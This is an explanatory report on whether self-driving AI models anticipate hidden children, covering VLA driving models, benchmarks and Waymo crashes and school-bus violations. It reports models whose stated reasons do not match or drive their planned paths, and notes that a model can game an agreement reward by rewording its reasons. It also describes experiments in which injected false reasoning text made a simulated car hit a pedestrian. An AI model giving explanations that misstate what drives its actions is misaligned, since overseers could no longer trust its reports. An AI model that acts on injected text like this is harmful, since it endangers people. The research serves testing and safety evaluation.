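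These results show that the best models of late 2026 are close to people at noticing when a scene turns dangerous, which the small models in earlier tests were not. But the hazards developed in view, so the results don't show whether the largest models can infer the presence of a hidden child.

They also show a problem with how tests score early warnings. In 29 per cent of the dashcam accident clips, most of the people warned before the official start of the hazard, compared with 10 per cent who warned equally early in safe clips. Some of them were probably anticipating the hazard. PaSBench-Video would have marked those warnings as too early, much as the British hazard perception test gives no points for a click before its scoring window opens. A model that warned when the ball appeared could lose marks for anticipating the hazard, which is the skill the test is supposed to measure.

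Vasileva's other experiment suggests a solution. It used a video editing model to erase the road user who was about to cause the accident in 207 clips. In a control version, the editing model changed only that road user's colour. Erasing the road user reduced warnings just before impact by 16 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model tested. Some models kept warning even when the edit had worked and a person saw nothing to warn about. In an ordinary accident clip, these false alarms would have counted as successes.

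Researchers could do the same with a precursor, such as a ball rolling into a street. They would make two versions of each recording, one with the ball erased and one with it recoloured, and stop both before any child appears. A model that relies on the ball should warn only in the recoloured version. Replacing the ball with a paper bag, and then with an empty pushchair, would test whether the model responds to what the object implies about people or to anything that moves across the road.

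## Whether the inference changes how a car drives

A model's warning about a child behind a parked car makes the child safer only if the car slows down. The warning is a sentence, but a planner outputs a path, usually a list of positions that the car should reach at fixed times. The path represents speed only through the spacing of these positions, so the model has to place them closer together to act on the warning. Positions a tenth of a second apart in time are 1.34 metres apart at 30 mph and 0.89 metres apart at 20 mph.

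Training a model on recordings doesn't guarantee that its inferences about other road users will change how the car drives. If each recording comes with the driver's path and a written reason for it, a network can learn to produce both directly from the images. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that some driving models work this way, so their reasons may sound coherent without having affected the path.

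### From a sentence to a path

One solution is to use a slow vision-language model (VLM) to guide a fast planner. In *DriveVLM* (2024), Tian, Gu and colleagues paired a VLM with a conventional driving system because VLMs are poor at spatial reasoning and need a lot of computing power. The VLM describes and analyses the scene, then proposes a rough path. According to *SOLVE* (2025), it does this only at a low frequency, and a faster network refines the result. The team, from Tsinghua University and the carmaker Li Auto, installed the combined system in a production vehicle. In other systems of this kind, according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), the VLM passes on only a short instruction such as "slow down". That would be enough in the ball example, if the instruction arrived in time and the planner followed it.

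A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a vision-language model trained further to output a path, often after writing a reason. The path can then depend on the reason, but the network may still learn to ignore the reason.

Developers can also reward a model when its words and its planned path agree. The model in *DriveMA* (2026) outputs a simple action in words before it plans a path. Before it was trained with this reward, it could generate the words for a right turn and then plan a nearly straight path that stopped too early. *DriveMA* reports that the reward raised agreement from 88.5 to 98.8 per cent.

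### How Alpamayo-R1 learns to give reasons

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes an NVIDIA VLA model that combines written reasons with a reward for agreement. NVIDIA started from Cosmos-Reason, its own VLM already trained on 3.7 million questions about images and video, many about the physical world. It then trained the model on driving data from an 80,000-hour collection from 25 countries, and fine-tuned it on 700,000 short recordings, each with a written reason for what the driver did.

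When a driver reacts to something, the label marks a moment about half a second before the car's behaviour changes. An annotator first watches only the two seconds before that moment and notes anything that could affect the driving, such as a pedestrian or a red light. The annotator then watches the next six seconds, picks the driver's decision from a fixed list, and writes a reason that mentions only what the first two seconds showed. NVIDIA wants people to label or check about a tenth of the data. Vision-language models such as GPT-5 label the rest in similar steps, so some of what they learned from text can enter the driving model through its labels.

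Suppose a driver brakes for a ball and a child runs out a second later. Under NVIDIA's rule about the first two seconds, the annotator has to give the ball as the reason for braking. Without the rule, an annotator who had watched the whole clip might write that the driver braked for the child, which would teach the model to explain its actions by things it can't yet see.

However, the fixed list has no decision for slowing down because somebody may be out of sight, though it includes yielding to particular road users and slowing for bends and speed bumps. NVIDIA also criticises older datasets for vague advice, such as to be cautious and watch out, that doesn't specify an action. Requiring a specific action makes the labels more precise, but a driver who eases off for a ball is being cautious about something that will probably not happen, and an annotator would have to force that into another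 category.

To produce a path, a second network reads the VLM's internal state, which reflects the images, the car's recent movement and the reason. It starts with random values for acceleration and steering and improves them in a few steps:

new values = old values + δ × v(old values, scene, reason)

Here v is the correction the network computes and δ is the step size. Five steps are enough for a path about six seconds long. The sentence giving the reason is an input to v, so a different sentence can produce a different path.

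The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers to the same scene and training favours those with higher rewards. Another AI model grades each reason from 0 to 5 against a reference. A simple program gives 1 if the path's speed and steering both match the stated action, and 0 otherwise. A third reward penalises collisions, jerky movement and distance from the human driver's path.

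### Driving with and without reasons

NVIDIA fine-tuned the same small model, with half a billion parameters, in three ways. For each scene, the model produced six paths. The table gives the average distance between the best of them and the path the driver took.

| What the model outputs | Ordinary test scenes | Difficult scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Path only | 0.834 m | 0.994 m |
| Short action, then path | 0.821 m | 0.928 m |
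| Reason, then path | 0.794 m | 0.868 m |

Written reasons helped most in the difficult scenes, where they reduced the error by 13 per cent. Naming an action gave about half of that improvement, and explaining the action reduced the error by another six centimetres. All three versions began with the same pretrained weights, so the comparison measures the effect of written reasons, not of text pretraining.

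Scoring only the best of six paths is also generous. If one path slows for a ball and five don't, the model gets full credit, although the car can follow only one path.

NVIDIA then let the model control a simulated car in 75 difficult scenes. With reasons, the car left the road in 11 per cent of scenes, compared with 17 per cent without them. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4 per cent to 3, a difference of about one scene, and the margins of error were two or three percentage points. The evidence that reasons helped the car stay on the road is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they reduced close encounters.

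The next table shows what happened as NVIDIA added the rewards. Path error here is for the single path the model considered most likely.

| Training | Grade for reasons | Agreement with path | Path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before rewards | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Reward for reasons | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Reward for agreement added | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
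| Safety reward added | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

When NVIDIA rewarded the model only for giving good reasons, its reasons got much better but it followed them less often. A developer who looked only at the reasons would have thought the model had improved. Rewarding agreement between the reason and the chosen path fixed the mismatch, at least by the measure used in the reward. But a model can also earn that reward by changing its reason to fit a path it would have chosen anyway, so agreement doesn't show that the reason influenced the path.

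### Changing the reason to see whether the path changes

Researchers can test that influence by altering the reason and leaving everything else alone. They have done this with two models that NVIDIA released: a version of Alpamayo-R1 without the reinforcement learning, and its 2026 successor, Alpamayo 1.5, which has it. (NVIDIA has since released Alpamayo 2 Super, whose model card *Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-based Memory* (2026) cites.)

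In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) had each model write its own reason, then edited that reason and measured how far the path moved. They subtracted the movement caused by a harmless paraphrase, because a model may react to any change of wording. The table shows the remaining effect in 349 recorded events, as a percentage of the effect of blanking the cameras. AutoVLA is a vision-language-action model from another group.

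| Edit to the reason | Alpamayo 1.5 | Alpamayo-R1 | AutoVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model rewrites the decision | 19% | 15% | 10% |
| A fixed template negates the decision | 18% | 3% | 1% |
| Reason deleted | 0% | 7% | 26% |

Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of its reasons more consistently than the others. AutoVLA responded more to whether any text was present. Blanking the cameras is a drastic change, so 19 per cent is not trivial. It moved the end of the path by about two metres.

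Yet deleting Alpamayo 1.5's reason changed the path no more than paraphrasing the reason did. Apparently the images usually contained enough information to drive by, and a wrong reason could worsen the path more easily than a right one could improve it.

Manalu and colleagues also compared Alpamayo 1.5's stated direction with its path. In the 155 scenes with a stated move to the left or right, the path ended on that side in only 71, about the rate expected by chance. The measure may account for some of the mismatches, since a car that moves over to pass a stopped lorry may be back in the middle of its lane by the end of the path.

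An experiment at Uber comes closer to the case of the hidden child. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) had Alpamayo 1.5 drive along an empty road in the CARLA simulator and kept replacing its stated reason with one about braking for a pedestrian. After 5.9 seconds the car had travelled 14.9 metres less than it would have otherwise, so it had averaged five or six miles per hour slower. A sentence about a person the cameras can't see can evidently slow this car down.

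A false statement can also make the model drive dangerously. Nguyen and colleagues put a pedestrian near the kerb and told the model that the road was clear and it should accelerate. The car hit the pedestrian in all four trials, and in three of four trials when the pedestrian stood in the middle of the lane. Without the false statement, the car always stopped. The false statement had no effect when a stopped car blocked the lane.

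Another model, ORION, slowed more in response to meaningless text than to a reason for braking. A braking explanation shortened its planned path by 0.44 metres on average, while the word "depicts" repeated over and over shortened it by 0.85 metres. ORION's words had matched its actions more often than Alpamayo's had, so checking only for agreement would have wrongly made ORION seem more trustworthy.

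CARLA's images look unlike the real streets Alpamayo was trained on, which probably made it rely more on text. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat their effect sizes as upper limits. In a test on a single real scene, *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) found that contradictory reasons didn't change Alpamayo 1.5's path at all.

These results are compatible if text matters most when the images don't clearly favour one action. A hidden child could be such a case, although an image of an empty road may itself favour maintaining speed. The experimenters wrote the warnings, and nobody has shown that Alpamayo writes one itself when a ball appears.

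A method used by Manalu and colleagues could test this. They erased objects that appeared in the models' stated reasons, such as a stopped truck, and ran the models again. The erased objects no longer appeared in the new reasons, but the new paths didn't always match those reasons. The erased-ball test suggested earlier should therefore record the car's planned speed as well as the model's reason.

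### Starting without pretraining

One way to test whether pretraining supplies useful priors is to train the same driving model with and without it. *AutoMoT* (2026) did this by replacing a pretrained VLM with the same network set to random weights and training it to plan. The planned paths got worse, especially further into the future. This would fit with pretraining helping the model anticipate, but random weights also remove what the VLM had learned about images, not only what it had learned from text, and a network with four billion parameters is hard to train from scratch on driving data.

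*SimLingo* (2025) reports a similar result for the part of a driving model that processes images. Training it from scratch made driving much worse. An image network pretrained on internet pictures and their captions scored 6.87 on a CARLA benchmark, while a common alternative pretrained on labelled photographs scored 2.71. Three runs of the same model scored between 5.3 and 6.9, so chance doesn't explain the gap. However, the better network was also larger, and captions mostly teach a model to recognise things.

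Models pretrained on video without text do nearly as well on ordinary driving as models that use language. The planner in *ReDrive* (2026) starts from the video model V-JEPA 2 and scores up to 89.9 out of 100 on the planning benchmark NAVSIM. More pretraining on driving video contributed only 0.3 points. *DriveWLA* (2026) combines a language model with a network that predicts future scenes, and scores 90.8. Its score fell to 89.1 without the language model and to 86.2 without the scene predictor. Language therefore helps a little, although NAVSIM contains few situations that require knowledge such as that a child may follow a ball into the road.

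Training a VLM to drive can also make it worse at answering questions about road scenes. Chembu and colleagues asked 13 models 7,285 questions about what affects a car in recorded scenes and what would happen if something changed. Cosmos-Reason 2 answered 70.6 per cent correctly. Alpamayo 1.5, which they treat as its counterpart with driving training, scored 36.9 per cent, below the 45.8 per cent expected from guessing. On questions about things that didn't yet affect the car but soon could, such as a pedestrian waiting beside a crossing, the two models scored 70.2 and 30.7 per cent respectively.

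Alpamayo scored below guessing, which suggests that it often failed to answer in the required form. Those failures counted as mistakes, so it may have lost less knowledge than its score implies. Another VLA model, OpenREAD, scored only 2.3 percentage points below the VLM it resembles. Chembu and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to OpenREAD's training, which rewarded correct answers separately from driving. Across all 13 models, accuracy on the questions had almost no relationship with accuracy in predicting the driver's path, at least in everyday traffic (a correlation of −0.1).

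### Waymo's rare events

Knowledge from text should be more useful in situations that driving data rarely contain. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) selected 4,021 clips of such situations from the recordings of Waymo's cars, and Waymo has published them. In a sample of 6.4 million miles, automatic filters kept 0.1 per cent, and people then reduced that to 0.03 per cent. The clips show flocks of birds, a falling scooter, and pedestrians hidden by weather or other objects. Stray balls are much rarer, appearing in about 0.00006 per cent of three-second clips on the illustrative figures used earlier.

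For each clip, trained raters choose three possible paths and give each a score. A path starts with 10 points, and typically loses two for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time and one for needless braking or inefficiency. A model's path then gets a score from each rated path:

score = rating × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

Here d is the distance between the two paths divided by the distance allowed. At 30 mph, a model's path can be up to 4 metres ahead of or behind the other path after three seconds, and up to 7.2 metres after five, without lowering its score. The sideways limits are a quarter as large. The model's final score is the best of its three scores, averaged over the two times, with a minimum of 4.

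This is a sensible way to score a swerve, but it can't detect a gentle precaution. A car that slows from 30 to 24 mph over five seconds ends up 6.7 metres behind one that holds its speed, which is close enough that both can get the same score. Slowing from 30 to 20 mph in three seconds does affect the score, because the car is 6.7 metres behind at three seconds, when only 4 metres are allowed.

The clips also contain part of the answer, because raters choose a moment when the recorded car has already started to react, and models receive the car's recent speeds. As in crossing prediction, a model can benefit from the driver's anticipation, though here the driver is sometimes Waymo's own software.

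Xu and colleagues compare six models entered in Waymo's 2025 competition:

| Model | Built on a VLM? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Poutine | Yes | 7.99 |
| UniPlan | No | 7.78 |
| HMVLM | Yes | 7.74 |
| DiffusionLTF | No | 7.72 |
| AutoVLA | Yes | 7.56 |
| Swin-Trajectory | No | 7.54 |

Poutine, which uses a VLM, won the competition, but the other two models with VLMs did no better as a group than those without. Poutine also had advantages unrelated to text. In *Poutine*, Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025) trained the model on 83 hours of additional driving, then used fewer than 500 rated frames to reward it for the kind of score that decided the competition. AutoVLA was rewarded for staying close to the recorded path, which is only loosely related to that score.

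DriveMA later reached 8.06. A version that output only a path scored 7.74, and naming an action first raised the score to 7.80. Most of the improvement came from further training on actions and from rewards.

Waymo's baseline is a simplified version of EMMA, its research model that uses Google's Gemini for both perception and planning. The baseline scored slightly below Swin-Trajectory, a small network with no language model, so any world knowledge in Gemini didn't give it an advantage here. But the baseline's input was a single 768-by-768-pixel image combining all eight camera views, with no earlier frames, so it couldn't have distinguished a rolling ball from a stationary one. The dataset also doesn't show what software drives Waymo's taxis.

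### Delay, and traffic that doesn't respond

On one of NVIDIA's workstation processors, Alpamayo-R1 needs 99 milliseconds to produce a reason and a path, compared with 29 for a path alone. At 30 mph, the car travels 0.9 metres in the extra 70 milliseconds. That delay is worth accepting for a warning that comes a second early, and it is far shorter than the 2.35 seconds that PR-Reasoner needed for its full answer. NVIDIA kept the delay short by limiting the reason to about 40 tokens, roughly a sentence or two, and generating the path separately. Generating both token by token would take 312 milliseconds.

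The tests are a greater limitation. WOD-E2E is open-loop, so a model proposes a path for a recorded scene but the car never follows it. Xu and colleagues chose this format because simulating the cameras realistically is too demanding. In an open-loop test that measures distance from the driver's path, a model scores lower for slowing down for a ball that the driver failed to notice. A model can also score well while barely using the camera images. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) trained VLMs to drive with different inputs removed. Manalu and colleagues report that planning stayed strong without images or reasoning, but got worse when the prompt no longer included written information about the situation.

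In a closed-loop test, the car follows the model's path and the model plans again from the resulting situation, so small effects can add up. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, the false pedestrian shortened each two-second plan by 0.35 metres, but the car ended up 15 metres behind after six seconds.

NVIDIA's simulator is closed-loop only for the car. It redraws the camera images as the car departs from the original route, while other vehicles and pedestrians repeat their recorded movements. A pedestrian who would have waited for a faster car still steps out at the same moment, and a driver behind the car doesn't brake when it slows down. A replay may be fairly realistic for a child chasing a ball, though, because the child probably wouldn't have looked at the car.

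## How driverless cars have behaved near children

Simulators do not settle how a car will behave near children on real streets, but driverless taxis now have a record there. The incident in that record most like the case of the hidden child happened on 23 January 2026, when a Waymo car with nobody aboard hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California.

### The Santa Monica crash

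Two federal agencies are investigating. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines why accidents happen and recommends changes, while the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles and can demand a recall.

The fullest account is the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), which describes a Waymo hitting a girl near a school. At about 8:30 am, the car dropped off a passenger at the stop sign in front of the school, turned left onto 24th Street and drove north at 17 mph. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one through its right rear door, on the side away from the Waymo. She went towards the front of that vehicle and crossed quickly through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV. The Waymo braked but hit her near its front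 right headlight, which means she was already most of the way across its path. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and reported minor injuries.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the notice that opened its investigation five days after the crash, instead describes the child running out from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB's March account draws on video from the school and the car, so it is probably the better guide to where the SUV stood. The difference matters a little for anticipation, because a double-parked SUV outside a school suggests that somebody is getting out, whereas a queue at a stop sign is ordinary traffic. But NHTSA also mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, so there were many precursors of a child running out, even without a ball.

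The speed limit where the car hit her was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. At the braking rate used earlier for a hard stop, 6.4 metres per second squared, the car would have needed about 4 metres to slow as much as Waymo says it did. It could have gone from 15 to 17 mph in the remaining 8 metres with only gentle acceleration. Taken at face value, the published figures therefore mean that the car either broke the 15 mph limit or was speeding up as it passed the queue, but they don't show which.

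Neither agency appears to have published a finding by early December 2026. NHTSA says it is examining whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the hour and the young pedestrians nearby, which concerns what the car did before the girl appeared. Waymo has mostly defended in public what the car did after she appeared.

### An attentive human who never slows down in advance

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* states that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Using a model it describes as peer-reviewed, the company estimates that a "fully attentive human driver" in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so that collision would have had more than five times the energy.

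The post doesn't name the model, but the description fits Waymo's NIEON model (non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict). Waymo (2022) describes this as essentially a driver who doesn't get distracted or tired, and uses it to evaluate new software. Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues give the details in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2022).

The method begins with a simulated or reconstructed traffic conflict, such as another driver running a red light. One part of the model estimates when an attentive person would respond, which varies because people respond sooner to some dangers than to others. Waymo can fit this part to real crashes and near-crashes in which the driver was looking ahead. A second part then simulates how the person would brake and steer. The simulation shows whether the cars still collide, and at what speed.

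The modelled human "inherits the pre-conflict behaviors" of the system under evaluation, here the Waymo car, including its approach speed. If the company used NIEON for Santa Monica, the modelled human drove past the school queue at about 17 mph because the Waymo did. Whichever model the company used, its human hadn't slowed much, since they were still doing 14 mph at contact.

Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that they gave the Waymo software and the modelled human driver the same approach to each conflict. This restriction is reasonable because it isolates what they call collision avoidance, the urgent braking or swerving that follows a surprise, from conflict avoidance, such as keeping a sensible speed and "managing occlusions". In 16 conflicts based on fatal crashes around Chandler, Arizona, the software prevented 12 collisions and the modelled human prevented 10. The software reduced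 the risk of serious injury by 93 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for the modelled human.

Those results support the view that Waymo's car reacts at least as well as an attentive person, although the sample is only 16 cases from one place and Waymo ran the test itself. They don't show whether a person would have approached more cautiously. According to the paper, the best drivers in such situations anticipate that a conflict may develop, act early to avoid it, and respond well if it happens anyway, but the paper's comparison covers only the response. For the same reason, the 14 mph figure cannot answer NHTSA's question.

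### What a slower approach would have been worth

The published speeds are enough for a rough estimate of what anticipation could have added. Under constant braking, a car loses the same amount of speed squared over a given distance, whatever speed it started from. The Waymo lost 17² − 6² before it reached the girl, so a car that began braking at the same place would have stopped at the point of contact if it had approached at:

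√(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9 mph

For the modelled human, who began braking later, the figure is:

√(17² − 14²) ≈ 9.6 mph

On this estimate, the car would have stopped just short of her if it had been travelling at 15 mph, the limit that had applied 12 metres earlier. Waymo gives the impact speed as "under 6 mph", so the highest speed from which the car could have stopped in time may be slightly above 15.9 mph.

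But a slower car covers less ground while its driver reacts, which leaves more room to brake. The second figure ignores this by assuming that slower and faster drivers start braking at the same spot, so it understates how well a cautious human would do. The table includes the effect, assuming that both drivers brake at 6.4 metres per second squared and that the human takes one second to react. Under these assumptions, Waymo's speeds imply that the girl appeared about 9 metres ahead and that the car took about two thirds of a second to react.

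| | Waymo's car | Modelled human |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at contact after approaching at 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| Distance covered while braking | 4.0 m | 1.5 m |
| Highest approach speed that avoids contact, braking from the same place | 15.9 mph | 9.6 mph |
| Highest approach speed that avoids contact, with the same reaction time | 16.3 mph | 13.7 mph |

The last figure stays between 13 and 14 mph for any assumed reaction time from 0.67 to 1.5 seconds. An attentive human driver who had slowed to 13 mph because of the school queue would therefore have stopped in time, despite reacting a third of a second later than the Waymo.

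This calculation is simplified. Real brakes take a moment to reach full force, and both drivers might have steered. It also assumes the girl appeared at the same distance from the car in every case, but a car that had slowed earlier would have been somewhere else when she ran out, which could have made the outcome better or worse. She had nearly crossed the car's path, so a car arriving a fraction of a second later might have missed her without stopping.

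### Was 17 mph careful enough?

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in autonomous vehicle safety, argued in Axios' *Robot vs. human* that a careful, competent driver would have adjusted to the chaos of a school drop-off, or taken another route, and so would never have needed a panic stop. He also pointed out that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records, which fits the experiments on novices.

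The calculation gives Koopman some support, since a modest reduction in speed would have been enough. It is less certain that most careful drivers would have slowed down that much. In the simulator experiments described earlier, even experienced drivers braked late for hidden pedestrians, and nobody has reported how fast human drivers were passing the same queue that morning.

Waymo has a stronger case than its use of the model suggests. The car was travelling 8 mph below the posted limit. A person driving at 25 mph, with the one-second reaction assumed above, would have reached the girl before the brakes had any effect. The Waymo reacted faster than that, and the girl walked away. So the car probably did better than some human drivers would have, and worse than a very careful one. The disagreement is largely about whether it has to match the very careful driver or only the ordinary one.

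It is also unclear whether the car was travelling at 17 mph out of caution. It may have held back because of the children and the queue, or it may still have been accelerating after its turn. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, asked Waymo to release the video, including what the child was doing before she emerged. NHTSA's questions are reproduced in Waymo's reply. The agency asked for at least 30 seconds of video from before each reported crash, together with the car's speed, its planned paths and the paths it predicted for other road users. It also asked how the cars detect children and groups of children. An investigator could compare the speed and the predictions to see whether the car's plan changed when it came upon the queue.

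### Assuming a child behind every van

A car would not need to learn what a school queue or a ball means if it always drove as though somebody were about to step out. Engineers can derive a speed limit for such a car from the stopping-distance formula. If the nearest place where a person could emerge is d metres ahead, the car has to be able to stop within d:

v × t + v² / 2a ≤ d

Solving for the speed gives:

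v ≤ a × (√(t² + 2d/a) − t)

With a reaction time of 0.67 seconds and the braking rate used above, a car could travel at 27 mph when the blind spot is 20 metres away, 17 mph at 10 metres and 5 mph at 2 metres. Beside a row of parked cars, there is always another blind spot level with the front bumper, where d is zero and the permitted speed is therefore also zero.

That is stricter than it needs to be, because a person takes time to get from behind a parked car into the path of a moving one. Call the sideways gap y and the person's speed w, so that they arrive y/w seconds after they appear. If they appear beyond the car's stopping distance, the car can stop. If they appear closer, the front of the car can still get past before they arrive, provided that the car at full speed covers at least its own stopping distance in that time:

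v × y/w ≥ v × t + v² / 2a

v ≤ 2a × (y/w − t)

| Sideways gap | Person's speed | Time to reach the car's path | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | Walking, 1.5 m/s | 2 s | 38 mph |
| 3 m | Running, 3 m/s | 1 s | 9 mph |
| 1.5 m | Walking, 1.5 m/s | 1 s | 9 mph |
| 1.5 m | Running, 3 m/s | 0.5 s | None |

(The rule protects people only from the front of the car. Somebody could still run into its side.)

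In the last row the person arrives before the brakes come on, so no speed is low enough. The queue in Santa Monica probably left a gap of 1.5 metres or less, since the street has one lane each way. If so, the car could not have passed at all under this rule. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, it could have passed at a little under 6 mph.

The best-known rules of this kind are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed in 2017. Scanlon and colleagues describe RSS as a set of constraints that keep a car out of situations in which a collision is unavoidable. For following another vehicle, the minimum gap is:

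gap = v₁ρ + ½αρ² + (v₁ + αρ)² / 2b − v₂² / 2B

The front car, travelling at speed v₂, brakes as hard as it can, at rate B. The car behind, at speed v₁, accelerates at rate α for ρ seconds before it responds, then brakes at a moderate rate b. If both cars start at 30 mph, ρ is 0.67 seconds, and α, b and B are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared, the gap needed to avoid a collision is about 25 metres. This is close to the two-second gap that learner drivers are taught.

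Planning for the worst therefore has little downside for traffic in a lane. RSS also has a rule about taking care where visibility is limited, and its result depends on the maximum speed the developer assumes for an unseen person. Under RSS, the car isn't responsible if a pedestrian moves faster than that, which is why the model is called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. IEEE 2846, a technical standard from 2022, sets out which assumptions about other road users any safety model has to make, such as their greatest speed, acceleration and braking, but leaves the numbers to whoever applies it.

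Worst-case rules therefore still need knowledge about people, in the form of a few chosen numbers. In the table, replacing a walking pedestrian with a running child cuts the speed past a three-metre gap from 38 to 9 mph. If a developer assumes a running child everywhere, the car drives very slowly along every street with parked cars. Restricting that assumption to mornings near schools avoids this, but the developer is then setting by hand a prior about where and when children are likely to run out.

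A car that crawls everywhere at 9 mph takes more than six minutes to travel a mile, compared with two minutes at 30 mph, and it delays everyone stuck behind it by the same amount. Using the earlier illustrative figures for a residential street, even if crawling prevented twice as many collisions with children as slowing to 20 mph, it would cause about 110 hours of delay for each collision prevented, compared with four minutes for slowing only when a ball appears.

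### When the law has already made the inference

American school buses signal clearly when children may be in the road, so other drivers don't have to recognise subtle cues. When a bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm, and other drivers have to stop and stay stopped. The law requires this whether or not a child is in view, because the signal is reason enough to expect one. A driverless car can therefore follow the rule by detecting the signal, even if it hasn't learned that children may cross.

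Waymo's cars have repeatedly failed to stay stopped for school buses. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. The car approached from a side street and stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its far side, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month and thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

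NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers a December recall of 3,067 vehicles, gives Waymo's explanation for why its cars sometimes drove on when they should have waited for a school bus. Waymo designs its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, which include school buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classed a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the road. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to this behaviour and no collisions. By 17 November, it had updated every affected car so that waiting for a school bus took precedence over clearing the road.

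The cars had the right rule for school buses, but another rule overrode it. Although the change concerned predicted intentions, the car's mistake was about whether it was obstructing a vehicle, and the report doesn't show a failure to anticipate children. Any hand-written expectation, including one about balls, can fail in the same way if something else in the software can override it.

Waymo also said that the sensors and software for detecting pedestrians had kept working while the cars drove past. This defence again relies on the car reacting to a child in time. The law requires drivers to stop because a child coming round the front of a bus may leave them no time to react.

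The violations continued after the update. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A Waymo travelling in the opposite direction stopped for a bus that was picking up pupils. It then sent a human remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus while it was stopped.

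Austin's school district documented 19 school bus safety violations by Waymo cars. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while pupils were travelling by bus, and later repeated the demand, according to Education Week (2026). Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped operating at those times. For Atlanta, Education Week reports nine violations since May 2025, while a Reuters report, Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), gives six. The Reuters report also says that in one of the Austin incidents, a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing.

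In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to review whether a recall had fixed the defect. Most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete. NHTSA has not yet determined why and is keeping the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Waymo says it has greatly improved how its cars behave around school buses and has received no citations since March.

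Outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate, or compare it with that of human drivers, without knowing both the total and how often the cars waited for a stopped bus. The later incidents are also weak evidence about how well the cars predict what children will do, because they may have several causes, including mistakes by remote assistants.

### Injury rates across the fleet

Waymo's overall record with pedestrians is much better than these cases suggest. In 2025, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, also at Waymo, compared 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver against a benchmark they built for human drivers in the same cities. On that benchmark, the cars were involved in 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian than human drivers would have been over the same distance. Waymo has an interest in the result, but a difference that large is unlikely to come entirely from the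 choice of benchmark.

An overall injury rate still can't show how well driverless cars anticipate children. Waymo's cars eliminate drunk, distracted and drowsy driving, generally keep to the speed limit, and have sensors covering every direction at once. Those advantages alone would prevent many collisions with adults in plain view. Suppose, for illustration, that children running out from behind something account for 5 per cent of injured pedestrians. A fleet that prevented none of those injuries but 97 per cent of all others would still reduce pedestrian injuries by 92 per cent overall.

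Counting only children would help, but child deaths are rare. By the national figures cited earlier, human drivers travel more than eight billion miles for each child pedestrian they kill. NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week in October 2025. At that pace the fleet would take nearly 80 years to drive that far, or about eight years with ten times as many cars. Injuries are more common, so a comparison of injured children will be possible sooner. That comparison would have to account for how often the cars pass schools and playgrounds. NHTSA has asked Waymo how many times each car has driven through a school zone.

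Even a low crash rate for children could come from fast braking alone. Successful anticipation is hard to find in crash records because a car that slows early enough avoids the crash, but it would show up in the cars' speeds. Waymo could compare its cars' speeds on one street near a school at 8:30 a.m. on school days and on Sundays, using only trips with similar traffic and no child in view. If the cars drive more slowly on school days, they are responding to something other than a visible child. That could be an expectation the software learned from driving data, or school hours stored in the car's map.
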